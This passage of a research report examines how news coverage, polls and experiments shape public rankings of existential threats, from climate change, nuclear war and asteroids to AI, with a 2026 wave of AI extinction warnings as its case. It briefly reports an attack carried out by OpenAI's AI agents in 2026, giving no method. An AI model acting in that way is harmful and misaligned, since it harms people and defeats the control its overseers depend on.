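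Both arguments can be true even if nobody is lying. Serazio allows that the risks may be real and that the warnings may still work as advertising. In Jacobin, Richard Seymour uses the word "criti-hype", which Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech coined for criticism that feeds on hype and adds to it. But Seymour doesn't doubt that Coxon and Hubinger mean what they say. He thinks the risk also gives the companies an excuse to build the technology, since they can argue that somebody less careful would otherwise do it.

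There is good evidence that the warnings are sincere. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) dates his work on AI risks to 2016, long before he had Anthropic to promote. Hawking had no AI company, and Coxon gave up his job. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) finds the talk of extinction by 2030 absurd but values Coxon's posts as a guide to what people inside the laboratories think. In a poll that month, about half of Americans said they believed the warnings were sincere.

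*Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (Lennard, 2026) argues that talk of the apocalypse draws attention away from data centres and AI weapons. This could be true even if the speakers are sincere, because it depends on how the public and the press respond to the warnings. The speakers' motives also can't settle how dangerous AI is. Sagan wanted disarmament and Gates wanted money for vaccines, and in both cases the useful question was whether the evidence supported their warnings.

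David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. Otherwise, he wrote, everyone would know this was "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt by established companies to shape the rules in their own favour. OpenAI had already put off selling shares to the public that year, and Altman gave safety work as the reason. Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and had begun to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Advertising alone would not explain steps that set the companies back, although six weeks is a short delay. Investors were still willing to buy shares in Anthropic, which had gone public on 19 November in what the Associated Press reported was the biggest share offering ever.

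## News archives: which threats the press covers and when

Most people heard the warnings of September 2026 through the news, where they competed for space with that week's other stories. News archives show how much space earlier threats got, and they provide a daily record, while pollsters have asked about extinction only every few years. To turn the archives into rankings, researchers use content analysis, the systematic counting and coding of the content of news articles.

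### The word "apocalypse" since 1980

In a 2024 article in The Conversation, two scholars, one of ancient ideas about the apocalypse and one of the modern press, described how they tracked coverage of nuclear war, disease, climate change and AI. They collected every article containing "apocalypse" or "apocalyptic" that *The New York Times*, *The Wall Street Journal* and *The Washington Post* published between 1980 and 2023, then dropped those centred on religion or entertainment. This left 9,380 articles that mentioned at least one of the four threats.

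Until the Cold War ended, the three newspapers linked nuclear war to the apocalypse more often than any other threat. Climate change and disease both overtook it in the 1990s, with roughly equal numbers of articles, and climate change was clearly first in the 2000s. After Covid arrived, the newspapers published almost three times as many articles linking disease to the apocalypse in the first four years of the 2020s as in the whole of the 2010s. AI was almost absent until 2015, but in 2023 it passed nuclear war for the first time.

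The two scholars treat their counts as a measure of public fear, citing research by Christopher Wlezien and Stuart Soroka, who found that news coverage reflects public opinion more than it directs it. The fall in nuclear coverage fits the American polls, in which fear of nuclear war had dropped sharply by the end of the 1980s. The rise in AI coverage fits less well. In YouGov's polls, nuclear war still ranked far ahead of AI in Britain in 2023 and in the United States in 2025.

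A search for one word also counts articles that have little to do with the end of the world. An article that mentions climate change and describes "apocalyptic" skies over a burning town is counted under climate change, even if nobody in it expects civilisation to collapse. An article on the size of Russia's arsenal isn't counted under nuclear war unless it uses the word. Journalists have fires, floods and crowded hospitals to describe, but nobody has attacked a city with a nuclear weapon since 1945. The method therefore probably overcounts climate change and disease relative to nuclear war.

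One article can also count for several threats. An article about the apocalypse that quoted the 2023 statement putting AI "alongside" pandemics and nuclear war would have added to the totals for all three. Such articles can't explain why AI passed nuclear war, since they add to both totals, but some of the nuclear articles of 2023 may have been mainly about AI.

Asteroids were not among the four threats, so the study can't show where they would have ranked, even in 1998, when newspapers briefly reported that one might hit Earth in 2028.

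### Twenty years of risk news

Most studies of risk in the news start from a danger the researchers have picked, such as swine flu, so they can't show how its coverage compared with that of other dangers. For *Media amplification under the floodlight*, Bryce, Dowling and colleagues (2025) instead searched for the language of risk in articles that 17 national American outlets published between January 2000 and July 2021. They kept articles containing "risk" and at least one related word, such as "threat", "harm" or "safety", which left 271,854 after they removed duplicates and irrelevant material. Software grouped these articles into 32 topics by the words that tended to occur together, and the researchers sorted the topics into seven categories.

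Domestic affairs, including crime, air safety and education, accounted for 32% of the risk articles in American outlets. Health made up 17%, entertainment 14%, geopolitics 13%, business 12%, and the environment and technology 6% each. Many of the entertainment articles were about sports injuries and the risks players took on the field.

The researchers then looked for bursts of coverage. After allowing for seasonal patterns and long-term growth, they searched each category for days with abnormally many articles. To count as an event, a story needed at least two such days within a month and at least 15 articles on each. Fourteen stories qualified:

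- the loss of the space shuttle Columbia
- the Iraq War
- the withdrawal of the painkiller Vioxx
- Hurricane Katrina
- the financial crisis
- the Fukushima nuclear accident
- tension between the United States and North Korea
- the 2017 hurricane season
- the American withdrawal from Afghanistan
- five separate stories about Covid

In all 14 bursts, journalists were reporting something that had happened or was under way. Widely reported warnings about AI from Hawking and Musk in 2014 did not produce a burst large enough to qualify, and neither did the meteor that exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk in 2013 and injured more than a thousand people. But the threshold was high enough to exclude even swine flu in 2009 and Ebola in 2014. The sample included only articles that used the word "risk", and it ends more than a year before the release of ChatGPT.

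The burst about tension with North Korea over its new weapons, the closest of the 14 to a threat of nuclear war, lasted two days. The burst about Covid's disruption of sport and entertainment lasted 169 days. Journalists had new Covid developments to report almost every day, but they soon run out of news about a nuclear crisis that stops short of war.

Covid also reduced coverage of other dangers. Risk articles in the health category rose by 2,368% during the outbreak, while the opioid crisis and women's health received less attention. Bryce and colleagues believe they are the first to demonstrate this effect. Climate coverage worldwide also dipped. Among the 22 years from 2004 to 2025, 2019 ranked fourth and 2021 first, but 2020 ranked only eighth.

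The 14 events together accounted for only about 3% of the articles. Most risk news was steady daily coverage of subjects that rarely produce a burst of articles.

### Coverage and deaths

The space newspapers give to ordinary causes of death is a very poor match for the number of people who die of each. Researchers can't make the same comparison for most extinction threats, because nobody has died of them.

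Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025) compares 15 causes of death in the United States in 2023 with the articles about them in *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and the Fox News website. Heart disease and cancer caused 56% of the deaths and got 7% of the coverage. Homicide and terrorism got more than half of the coverage, although terrorism killed 16 people that year. The three outlets covered the causes in similar proportions, despite their different politics.

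Terrorism's share of *New York Times* coverage was more than 18,000 times its share of deaths, but this most extreme figure is also the least reliable. Acisu (2025), who documented the method, explains that the article count includes coverage of terrorism in foreign conflicts. The death count includes only American deaths, and Hamas's attack on Israel filled American newspapers in October 2023. This mismatch doesn't explain the neglect of heart disease. Acisu also repeated the count with more than 200 American outlets and got similar results.

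Acisu's team counted only articles that mentioned a cause of death several times, to exclude passing references. This often cut the totals by half or more. Covid's total fell by the largest share because many articles about schools or the economy had mentioned it once. The "apocalypse" study counted any article that mentioned a threat, so its Covid surge may include many passing mentions.

Because a gap in a single year could be a quirk of that year, Isch's *Death in the news* compared monthly deaths from 14 causes with articles in several major American newspapers from 1999 to 2020. Changes in deaths explained only about 2% of the changes in coverage. The newspapers published one article for every 323 deaths from heart disease, one for every three homicides and 36 for every death from terrorism.

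The usual explanation for why the press covers murder more than heart disease is that news has to be new. Nearly 2,000 Americans die of heart disease every day, so tomorrow's headline would be the same as today's, whereas each murder has its own victim and story. Editors also see that readers click on murder stories more often.

Isch and his colleagues closely read about 1,540 articles and found that those on dramatic dangers such as homicide often discussed policies, while those on chronic illness mostly discussed what individuals could do, such as losing weight. If the same holds for larger threats, coverage of a dramatic danger may help it get a government programme in a way that the same number of articles on a less dramatic one would not. The study didn't examine whether any of the articles affected government budgets.

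### Climate change: weather, summits and politicians

Climate change, somewhat like heart disease, can be hard to cover as news because it happens gradually. The Media and Climate Change Observatory, a research group at the University of Colorado Boulder, has counted articles containing "climate change" or "global warming" for every month since January 2004. It now covers 59 countries and 14 languages.

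Media coverage of climate change peaked in 2021. According to the Media and Climate Change Observatory's *A Review of Media Coverage of Climate Change and Global Warming* (2025), coverage in 2025 was 38% lower than in 2021 and ranked tenth of the 22 years compared. Warming continued over this period, but 2024, the hottest year on record, ranked only seventh for coverage.

The fall continued into 2026 and then slowed. The Media and Climate Change Observatory's *Windfall war profits* (2026) puts coverage in the first eight months of the year 25% below the same months of 2025, but coverage in August alone was only 2% below the previous August. Europe accounts for much of the recovery. After a summer of record heat, drought and wildfires there, its newspapers published 33% more on climate change than in the previous August. In North America, coverage was still slightly down. So extreme weather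 does bring climate change back into the news, but mainly in the regions it hits.

Politicians also affect how much coverage climate change gets. In January 2025, American television coverage of it rose by 168% from the previous month, as fires burned around Los Angeles and Donald Trump returned to office and announced that the country would leave the Paris climate agreement. The fires and the inauguration were too close together for a monthly count to separate their effects.

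The United Nations climate summit that November is a better test, because summits usually increase coverage. The five leading American newspapers published 362 articles on climate change that month, fewer than in any other month of the year except May. Worldwide, coverage did rise slightly. The journalist Chris Mooney, whom the observatory quotes, points out that the Trump administration sent nobody to the summit, which gave American reporters less to write about. But he thinks a general loss of urgency was the larger cause.

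The conservative blogger Anthony Watts attributes the 2007 peak to former vice-president Al Gore, whose film *An Inconvenient Truth* came out in 2006. He attributes the 2009 peak to "Climategate", the leak of climate scientists' emails, which he says his website was the first to report. He may overstate the leak's effect, because a major United Nations summit in Copenhagen also took place at the end of that year.

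#### Whether the fall is real

American figures show a steeper drop in climate coverage than the worldwide ones. Truthdig's *Climate Coverage Plunges, Though Crisis More Dire Than Ever* (2026) reports on a search of 248 American online outlets by the media-criticism group FAIR, which found the phrase "climate change" in 2.4% of articles in 2021 and 1.3% in 2025. These are shares of all articles, so a general fall in the number of articles can't explain the decline. A separate count by Media Matters, another press-monitoring group, found that climate coverage on the main commercial television networks fell by 35% in 2025.

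Some of the decline could still come from a change in vocabulary. James Painter, who studies climate journalism, told Report Earth's *The worrying question about climate journalism right now* that British newspapers have written a lot about the government's "net zero" target for emissions, sometimes without using either of the observatory's search terms. In an analysis of 73,000 articles, listed in Skeptical Science's weekly news roundup (2025), he concluded that the British media were separating climate change from net zero. Painter still thinks British coverage has really dropped, because there have been fewer events that editors consider newsworthy and the government is paying less attention to a subject that has become politically toxic.

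Newsrooms have also lost climate reporters. The Nation (2026) reports that *The Washington Post* gutted its climate team during a larger round of layoffs, and that CBS cut its team too. These cuts could keep coverage low even after a dramatic event.

Public interest doesn't seem to have fallen as fast as press coverage. About two-thirds of Americans still say they are worried about climate change, according to Yale polling quoted in the Media and Climate Change Observatory's *It reads like satire* (2026), although they hear about it less often and the war with Iran has taken over much of the news. Using article counts to measure public worry would have indicated a collapse that the polls don't show.

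### AI: extinction among other harms

Articles about AI cover jobs, fraud and privacy much more often than the end of humanity. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, collected 42,853 English-language articles about AI from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to identify articles that reported at least one harm (16,312 of them) and to sort the harms into categories. One article could belong to several categories.

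Harms to society, mainly lost jobs and political deception, appeared in 50.6% of the 16,312 articles. Harms to people's rights, such as discrimination and breaches of privacy, appeared in 32.9%, effects on people's minds, including over-reliance on AI, in 14.2%, and abusive or dangerous content in 8.3%. Existential risk was fifth with 7.2%, ahead of environmental damage with 1.9%. About 1,180 articles mentioned existential risk, less than 3% of all the AI coverage the researchers had collected.

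In this sample, harms to society appeared seven times as often as existential risk, which is relevant to the complaint that talk of the apocalypse distracts people from the harm AI already does. But the researchers counted articles without measuring their prominence, and one front-page story about extinction may reach more people than a dozen reports on copyright. They also couldn't collect most paywalled articles, so the sample is missing part of the output of some large newspapers.

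Existential risk's fifth place is uncertain. The researchers had 12 broad categories and analysed only the six that GPT-4o recognised best, so one of the others might have ranked above existential risk. GPT-4o had also put about 15% of harms in a clearly wrong category when the researchers compared its sorting with their own on 1,060 harms. The gaps are wide enough that the order of the top two is reliable, but abusive content and existential risk are only a point apart.

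#### How an outlet's politics changes the order

Right-wing outlets mentioned existential risk in 9.1% of their articles about AI harms, compared with 6.8% for left-wing outlets. With sorting errors on that scale, a gap of about two points is weak evidence of a real difference. Differences between regions were about as small. Europe and the Middle East had the highest share of coverage mentioning existential risk, at 9.0%, and Africa had the lowest.

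A second study, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* by Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, sorted articles more reliably and found a clearer political pattern. It examined 12,385 articles from six countries, including 7,893 from the United States. It used different categories, and GPT-4o agreed with human coders much more closely. The table shows the percentage of articles in American outlets at either end of the political range that mentioned each of four kinds of harm.

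| Harm | Left-wing outlets | Right-wing outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Economic, social and environmental damage | 36.7 | 25.7 |
| Malicious use | 36.2 | 43.1 |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 24.9 | 36.1 |
| Misinformation | 21.6 | 20.8 |

Left-wing outlets covered economic damage and malicious use the most, in almost equal amounts. Right-wing outlets covered malicious use by far the most, followed by discrimination. But the two sides often meant different things by the same harm. Discrimination in left-wing articles included software that turned down black mortgage applicants, while in right-wing articles it included chatbots biased against conservatives and Google's Gemini drawing America's founding fathers as people of colour.

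This study groups extinction with failures and safety problems in AI systems, a category in which the two sides again differed. Left-wing outlets wrote about unreliable products, such as chatbots whose safeguards are easy to break, while right-wing outlets concentrated on mass harm, loss of control and extinction. Both samples end in October 2024, probably before most of the rise in liberals' concern that YouGov found.

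The political split looked different a few years earlier. In a 2018 Reuters Institute study of British coverage of AI, which Allaham and colleagues quote, Brennen found that right-leaning outlets emphasised economics and geopolitics, while left-leaning ones emphasised ethical problems such as discrimination and privacy. Roe and Perkins later examined British headlines about ChatGPT and AI and found no strong polarisation. The AI dangers each side emphasises seem to change with the technology and the politics of the time.

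#### Predictions and incidents

Journalists can report many of AI's more common harms as events. The six-country study mentions Porscha Woodruff, whom police wrongly arrested when she was eight months pregnant because facial-recognition software had matched her to a carjacking suspect. Nobody could report human extinction from AI as an event, so the articles about it in these samples must rest almost entirely on predictions made in interviews, open letters or research papers. Among the five threats, AI is therefore the clearest case of coverage that follows statements rather than events. This fits the "apocalypse" study, in which AI passed nuclear war in the year of the pause letter and the statement on extinction, although there was no AI disaster to report.

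The release of ChatGPT complicates this because it was also an event. It gave editors a reason to care what AI researchers thought. Hawking and Musk had given some of the same warnings in 2014 and drawn far less attention. Prominent speakers seem to get much more coverage when readers can already see something happening.

By the summer of 2026 journalists had incidents to report, including the attack by OpenAI's agents, as well as predictions. Within weeks, Coxon resigned and the company heads called for a slowdown. A count of that year's articles could separate the influence of incidents from that of people's warnings only if somebody also recorded which of the two each article began with.

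## Experiments and before-and-after studies: what changes people's rankings

Counting articles can show what the press covered, but not whether the coverage changed anybody's mind. The best way to find out is to change the news that some randomly chosen people see and compare them with the rest. Iyengar, Peters and Kinder did this in *Experimental Demonstrations of the "Not-So-Minimal" Consequences of Television News Programs* (1982). They paid residents of New Haven, Connecticut, $20 to come to Yale University and watch what the residents believed were recordings of the previous evening's national news.

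In November 1980, researchers showed 13 people news broadcasts edited to include four extra stories, 18 minutes in all, about weaknesses in America's defences. Another 15 people saw broadcasts with no stories about defence. The first group ranked defence sixth of eight national problems beforehand and second, behind inflation, the day after the last broadcast. The other group's ranking of defence barely changed.

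Iyengar and colleagues repeated the experiment the following February with three groups of about 15 people. Defence rose from sixth to fourth among those who saw extra stories about it, and pollution rose from fifth to second among those who saw extra stories about pollution. Extra stories about inflation made no difference, probably because participants had already rated its importance at 18.5 out of 20 on average. Similarly, more coverage may do little to raise the ranking of nuclear war, which already tops most lists, but may raise a threat near the bottom much more.

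These experiments show that news can reorder people's priorities, but they are weak evidence of how much or for how long. The groups were tiny, and the researchers randomly assigned whole viewing sessions, not individuals. They took their last measurement only 24 hours after the final broadcast, and they asked about the importance of national problems, not the chance of extinction.

Problems that featured prominently in the edited news also counted for more in viewers' overall ratings of the president. A politician might therefore have reason to act on a threat that is in the news even if few voters call it their top priority.

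### Whether news leads or follows

The researchers chose the stories in the experiment, but editors normally choose them and may be responding to their readers. Wlezien and Soroka (2023), in *Media Reflect! Policy, the Public, and the News*, tested this with American data on defence, welfare and health spending from 1980 to 2018. They measured public opinion with a regular national survey that asks whether the government spends too little, too much or about the right amount on each area. To measure news coverage, they counted the sentences in articles from 17 major newspapers that mentioned spending going up and subtracted the number that mentioned it going down.

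They then tested whether news coverage or public opinion changed first. If coverage leads, last year's coverage should help predict this year's opinion, even after accounting for last year's opinion. If coverage follows, last year's opinion should help predict this year's coverage. The second pattern was clear, but the first was too weak to distinguish from chance.

Wlezien and Soroka found more influence from the news when they split each year in two to match the budget calendar. Coverage late in one year then helped predict opinion the next spring, although this evidence was weak and disappeared in some versions of the analysis. Coverage early in the year also helped predict that year's spending decisions, about as strongly as public opinion did. They concluded that the news has some influence on opinion and spending but mostly reflects them.

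Wlezien and Soroka's conclusion may not apply to all five existential threats. Most Americans have some experience of health care and taxes, but almost nobody has experienced an asteroid impact or an AI takeover, so people depend more on the news to judge those threats. Wlezien and Soroka accept that coverage may matter more on subjects they did not study. News mentions of AI in 2014 could hardly have reflected public worry, because so few people were worried about AI.

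They also found that when the government raised spending on something, fewer people wanted it to raise spending further. Political scientists compare this to a thermostat, which turns the heating down as the room warms up. If people respond the same way to spending on existential threats, a new programme could reduce the public pressure that helped create it, even if nobody became less afraid.

### What moved concern about climate change

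The fullest attempt to measure what changes public concern about one of the five threats is *Shifting public opinion on climate change* (2012), by Brulle, Carmichael and Jenkins. No single pollster had asked about climate change often enough to provide a continuous record of concern, so they combined 74 surveys by six polling organisations, with 14 different questions and 84,086 respondents, into one figure for each quarter from 2002 to 2010.

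The researchers tracked how the answers to each question changed over time and combined those changes into a single index, which corresponds roughly to the percentage of Americans who saw climate change as a serious threat. Averaging the raw percentages would not have worked, because more people call climate change a "serious problem" than a "major threat", so the average would move whenever the mix of questions changed.

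The index stayed between about 41 and 45 until 2005, according to *Political leaders play key role in how worried Americans are* (2012), a summary from Ohio State University. It climbed steadily from the start of 2006 to a peak of about 53 in the third quarter of 2007, then fell below 45 by the end of 2008. It rose briefly in the spring of 2009, when the House of Representatives debated and voted on a climate bill, then returned to its old level. Gallup's polls show a similar rise and fall. The share of Americans who worried "a great deal" about global warming went from 26% in 2004 to 41% in 2007 and 28% in 2010, according to *Shifting public opinion on climate change*, a guide to the research for reporters from The Journalist's Resource.

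Brulle and colleagues then looked for events that had coincided with changes in the index. The table shows their measures, as listed in Solving for Pattern's *Robert Brulle* (2013), and their findings.

| Possible cause | How they measured it | Estimated effect on concern |
|---|---|---|
| Politicians | Statements, votes and hearings on climate in Congress | The largest. Democrats' statements raised concern and Republicans' votes against environmental bills lowered it |
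| The economy | Unemployment and national income | The second largest. Recession lowered concern |
| News | Stories on network television, in *The New York Times*, and in three news magazines | Raised concern, but only for a short time |
| Campaigners | Stories in environmental and conservative magazines, and mentions of Al Gore's film *An Inconvenient Truth* | Small, apart from the film |
| Science | Research articles, popular science magazines and major reports | None from routine research, slight from major reports and popular magazines |
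| Weather | Extremes of heat, rain and drought | None nationally |

They also found that much of the news coverage followed the economy and what politicians and campaigners were doing. This fits Wlezien and Soroka's view that the news is often a reflection, although here it mainly reflects politicians. Brulle and Jenkins, in *Partisan Battles and Shifting Public Opinion on Climate Change*, add that the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan lowered concern about climate change. Concern about one danger can therefore fall because of unrelated events.

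#### How far to trust the estimates

The model accounted for nearly 80% of the changes in concern, according to Columbia University's State of the Planet (2012). But Brulle and colleagues used about 18 measures to explain only 36 quarterly figures, and with so many measures for so few observations, some will fit by luck.

The figures also contain only two big movements, a rise and a fall. During the rise, senior Republicans such as John McCain were working with Democrats on climate bills, Gore's film won two Academy Awards, and the economy was growing. During the fall, the parties moved apart, the film's publicity faded, and the financial crisis began. Several causes changed together each time, so it is hard to tell from the data how much each contributed.

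The finding that politicians' cues mattered most fits the elite-cue theory well, but the same data could also be explained by worried voters influencing Congress, which then reinforced their worry.

Two of the three researchers later extended the series to the end of 2013. They found that politicians, campaigners and the economy still mattered, but this time the weather did too. They acknowledged that their model probably had too many variables for the number of observations. If three more years of data can change the result for weather, the table is a better guide to which causes matter most than to which have no effect.

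Other research also suggests that the weather's effect is small. Peter Howe of Utah State University, interviewed by the Niskanen Center, an American think tank, finds that heat and natural disasters have limited and inconsistent effects on opinion, mostly on people's basic awareness of climate change. By contrast, the share of Britons choosing nuclear war rose by 18 points after the invasion of Ukraine. This is probably because people could see the link between the invasion and nuclear war without an explanation, while they see a heatwave as evidence about the climate only if someone tells them it is, and American politicians disagreed about that.

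#### *An Inconvenient Truth*

Gore's film was the only piece of campaigning that Brulle and Jenkins found to have a strong effect, and the effect was brief. Brulle told the television programme *Frontline* that the news coverage of the film mattered, not the number of people who saw it in cinemas. Their measure cannot test this, because it counts only how often *The New York Times* mentioned the film. A test would have required interviews with people who saw the film and people who only heard about it.

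### *The Day After*

Researchers interviewed both kinds of people in 1983, when between 80 and 100 million Americans watched ABC's nuclear-war drama *The Day After*. The higher estimate is from *Remember! It's Only a Movie!* (Overpeck, 2012). Many people expected the film to turn the public against nuclear weapons.

For *Before and after the day after*, Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986) telephoned random samples of Americans on the evening *The Day After* was broadcast, some before the film and some after. The surveys were only a few hours apart, so hardly anything except the film could have changed people's answers. Opinions about nuclear war and armaments stayed much the same. The researchers also found no sign of a new movement in the number of people contacting the White House, Congress, ABC, counselling services and anti-nuclear groups. They were surprised by one change, a "rally-round-the-flag"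 effect that helped President Reagan, whose arms policies the film's critics had expected it to damage.

Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, got a different result. They surveyed the same households two weeks before the broadcast and again afterwards. In the second survey, nuclear war was more prominent in people's minds, and their estimates of its likelihood had changed. They thought they had less chance of surviving one, wanted less to survive it, and felt less able to help prevent it. Yet they were also more likely to intend to join anti-nuclear activities, especially if they had watched the film.

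The timing of the two studies could explain much of this disagreement. By the evening of the broadcast, Americans had been reading about the film for weeks, so anybody affected by the publicity would already have given Crossen's team the changed answer in the "before" survey. Schofield and Pavelchak started earlier and found that many of the changes also occurred in people who never watched the film. They attributed this to the public controversy about it, much as Brulle later did with *An Inconvenient Truth*. But other things can also change people's minds in two weeks, and because the publicity reached almost everyone in the country, there was no true comparison group.

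The studies also asked about different things, with Crossen and colleagues concentrating on what people thought of weapons and policy, and Schofield and Pavelchak on feelings and expectations. In the *Time* polls of the same autumn, the share of Americans who worried "a lot" about nuclear war barely changed between September and December. The evidence suggests that the film made nuclear war more vivid and people gloomier about it, without making them want different policies. Nobody asked whether it had changed how people ranked nuclear war against other threats.

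### DiCaprio's Oscar speech

A famous person's speech reaches people more suddenly than a film that has had weeks of publicity, so its effect is easier to date. On 28 February 2016, in an Oscar acceptance speech watched live by 34.5 million television viewers, Leonardo DiCaprio ranked climate change first, calling it "the most urgent threat facing our entire species". *Big Data Sensors of Organic Advocacy* (Leas, Althouse and colleagues, 2016) measured the reaction.

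The study used earlier data to forecast how many tweets, news articles and Google searches there would have been about climate change without the speech, then compared the forecast with the actual numbers. There were more than 250,000 tweets, 636% above the forecast and the most in the study's five years of records. That rise was over three times the average daily rise during the Paris climate summit a few months earlier, and over five times the rise on Earth Day. Google searches for "climate change" were 261% above the forecast on the day of the speech, 78% above it the next day, and still 39% above it four days later.

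The speech very likely caused this. Searches for "climate change" rose in the same hour, and searches for "hottest year", a phrase from the speech, were 342% higher than forecast. Searches for "electric car", which DiCaprio did not mention, stayed at their usual level. News coverage may also have risen, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no rise at all, so the increase in public attention may not have depended on much extra coverage.

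None of these figures measures how people rank threats. Somebody who searches for "climate change" may already be worried about it, may have just become curious, or may be looking for evidence that DiCaprio was wrong. The tweet counts included mockery as well as praise. Leas and colleagues leave open whether events like this can change opinions.

The extra searches were also few compared with the speech's audience. Leas and colleagues estimated about 320,000 extra searches for "climate change" and "global warming". Even if each came from a different viewer, that would be under 1% of the audience, and the count covered English-language searches from around the world. A poll of 1,000 people could not detect a change in the views of so few.

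To show that DiCaprio's speech had raised climate change in people's rankings, a study would have had to ask the same people about several threats before and after it, and again once the searches had fallen off. That would have been difficult, because nobody knew in advance that he would talk about the climate.

### A talk about AI at Harvard

In March 2026 Nate Soares and Greg Kestin gave the audience at Soares's talk at Harvard the same short survey before and after the event. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns of extinction from AI, and the talk was about a book he had co-written, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He spoke for 13 minutes, then took questions and counterarguments for 35 minutes from Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, and then took questions from the audience. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both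 surveys.

On average, these 89 people put the chance that AI would cause extinction, or something similarly permanent and severe, at 50.5% before the event and 56.9% afterwards. Most did not change their answer, but 29 raised their estimate and six lowered it. The averages are approximate because people chose from seven ranges, some 20 points wide, and the researchers used the middle of each range.

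Estimates changed most among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject. Nine raised their estimate and nobody lowered theirs, an average rise of 12 points. Among the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimate and nobody raised theirs. This suggests that a warning changes people's minds mostly when the argument is new to them. In ordinary life, though, the people who know least about a subject are also the least likely to hear a talk on it, so a public warning may not reach the people it would affect most.

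This result is hard to generalise for several reasons. The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and its starting estimate was ten times the 5% median that AI researchers gave to a similar question in 2023. Some people may have felt they ought to agree with the speaker, although the survey was anonymous. The study had no comparison group that attended a talk on something else, and nobody asked the audience again a month later. Soares also had a stake in the result because he co-wrote both the book and the study.

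The event made people rate AI as more dangerous. Agreement with the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement rose from 93% to 96%, and strong agreement from 73% to 85%. The statement does not rank AI against pandemics or nuclear war, so the survey could not show whether AI had overtaken other threats in people's rankings.

### What caused the worry of September 2026

None of these studies covers anything like the events of September 2026, when the heads of the largest AI companies called for slower development. *Politico*'s pollster began interviewing the next day, and most respondents saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity. The polls cannot show that the executives' call frightened the public.

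Part of the rise came too early for September's speakers to have caused it. The share of people naming AI in the Existential Risk Observatory's open question had already risen ten points between December and August. Answers to Quinnipiac's question about whether AI does more harm than good in daily life barely moved between March and September. That question wasn't about extinction, so the speakers may still have had an effect, but the answers give no sign that the public had suddenly turned against AI.

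Even if worry about extinction did jump that month, at least four explanations would fit it:

- **The speakers.** People may have trusted Coxon, who had resigned over the danger, or been struck that company heads were warning about their own products.
- **The incidents.** The attack by OpenAI's agents could have alarmed people whoever commented on it.
- **The coverage.** Journalists reported the incidents and the warnings together, and the amount of coverage may have mattered more than what anybody in it said.
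- **The politicians.** People may have been taking their cue from their own party.

The public may also have helped to prompt the warnings, because company heads read polls and worry had been growing since the spring. The company heads spoke on the same day, and no poll is quick enough to separate the effect of each one's warning.

Comparing people who heard the warnings with people who didn't would not solve the problem, because people who follow the news closely differ from others in age, education and politics. As with *The Day After*, people who missed the warnings would still have heard others talking about them.

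#### A study that could settle it

Researchers could distinguish between the first two explanations by randomly assigning people to read about the agents' attack, the company heads' warning, both, or something unrelated. If the warning changed people's rankings only when they had also read about the attack, that would support the idea that prominent speakers need an event to point to. Giving more groups the same warning attributed to different speakers, such as a researcher, a company head and a politician from each party, would show whether it matters who is speaking.

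Everyone would then rank all five threats, since people can worry more about AI without ranking it higher. The researchers would interview them again after a month, because the effects of news on climate concern and of the Oscar speech on searches both faded quickly. To have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference between two groups, they would need about 1,600 people in each, many times more than attended the Harvard talk.

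An experiment like this would probably understate the warnings' effect in September, since most participants would have heard them already. It would also miss the effect of seeing the same story everywhere for a week. Interviewing people whom a pollster had questioned that summer would help with both problems, since comparing their answers would show who had changed their mind, though not why.

News outlets could provide the strongest test, because editors can randomly choose when to publish articles that are not tied to the day's events, while nobody can randomize when a company head speaks out. Between 2014 and 2016, small groups of American outlets agreed to publish articles on subjects such as immigration and climate in whichever of two similar weeks political scientists picked at random. In the chosen weeks, people posted about 10% more on Twitter about the subject, and the effect was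 gone within six days. This experiment didn't measure rankings either, but if a pollster asked people to rank the five threats in both weeks, the same method could show whether coverage of AI makes people rank it higher.

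## Historical records: how asteroid defence became a NASA duty, 1980 to 2005

In 1980 no American agency had the job of looking for objects that might hit Earth. By the end of 2005, the law had given that job to NASA. This change happened only once, so researchers can't study its causes with a randomized experiment, as they can with the effects of news stories. Instead, historians have to put the events and decisions in order, and the records on asteroids are good enough to do this.

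Much of this history comes from two astronomers, Clark Chapman and David Morrison, who took part in most of the events and campaigned for an asteroid search. Their accounts are detailed, but where people disagreed, they give one side's view.

### Forty years of knowing about the danger

Astronomers found the first asteroid whose path crosses Earth's in 1932, and by 1941 the Harvard astronomer Fletcher Watson was writing about the danger of a collision. In the late 1960s, engineering students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology worked out how they would stop an asteroid heading for Earth. *History of the Asteroid/Comet Impact Hazard* (Chapman, 1998) says this study had no political backing and "led nowhere".

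In 1980 the physicist Luis Alvarez, his son Walter, a geologist, and their colleagues proposed that the dinosaurs died out after an asteroid about ten kilometres wide hit Earth and threw up enough dust to darken the whole planet. At Gubbio in Italy they had found a thin layer of rock from that time with an unusually high amount of iridium, a metal that is rare in Earth's crust but common in asteroids. Scientists recognised the crater, under the Yucatan peninsula in Mexico, about ten years later. Morrison (2005) writes in *Defending the Earth Against Asteroids* that the revolutionary part was the idea that an object with a billionth of Earth's mass could change the course of evolution.

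The Alvarez paper may not have been what drew NASA to the subject. NASA's *Introduction* to its 1992 report on the hazard dates serious scientific attention from the paper, but Chapman found no evidence that it led to NASA's first meeting on the hazard. In June 1980 NASA's outside advisers held a retreat to find new themes for the agency. One group, which included Barney Oliver of Hewlett-Packard, suggested studying the danger from asteroids and comets. NASA followed up with a workshop at Snowmass, Colorado, in July 1981.

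The Snowmass group compared impacts with other natural hazards and discussed using nuclear explosives to destroy an approaching object. Its members wrote a 90-page draft report, which NASA never released. Chapman later interviewed the people involved and concluded that this was mainly because the chairman, the geologist Eugene Shoemaker, had taken on too much work and never finished the report. Another member, George Wetherill, had also worried that talk of nuclear weapons in space would make the Cold War more dangerous.

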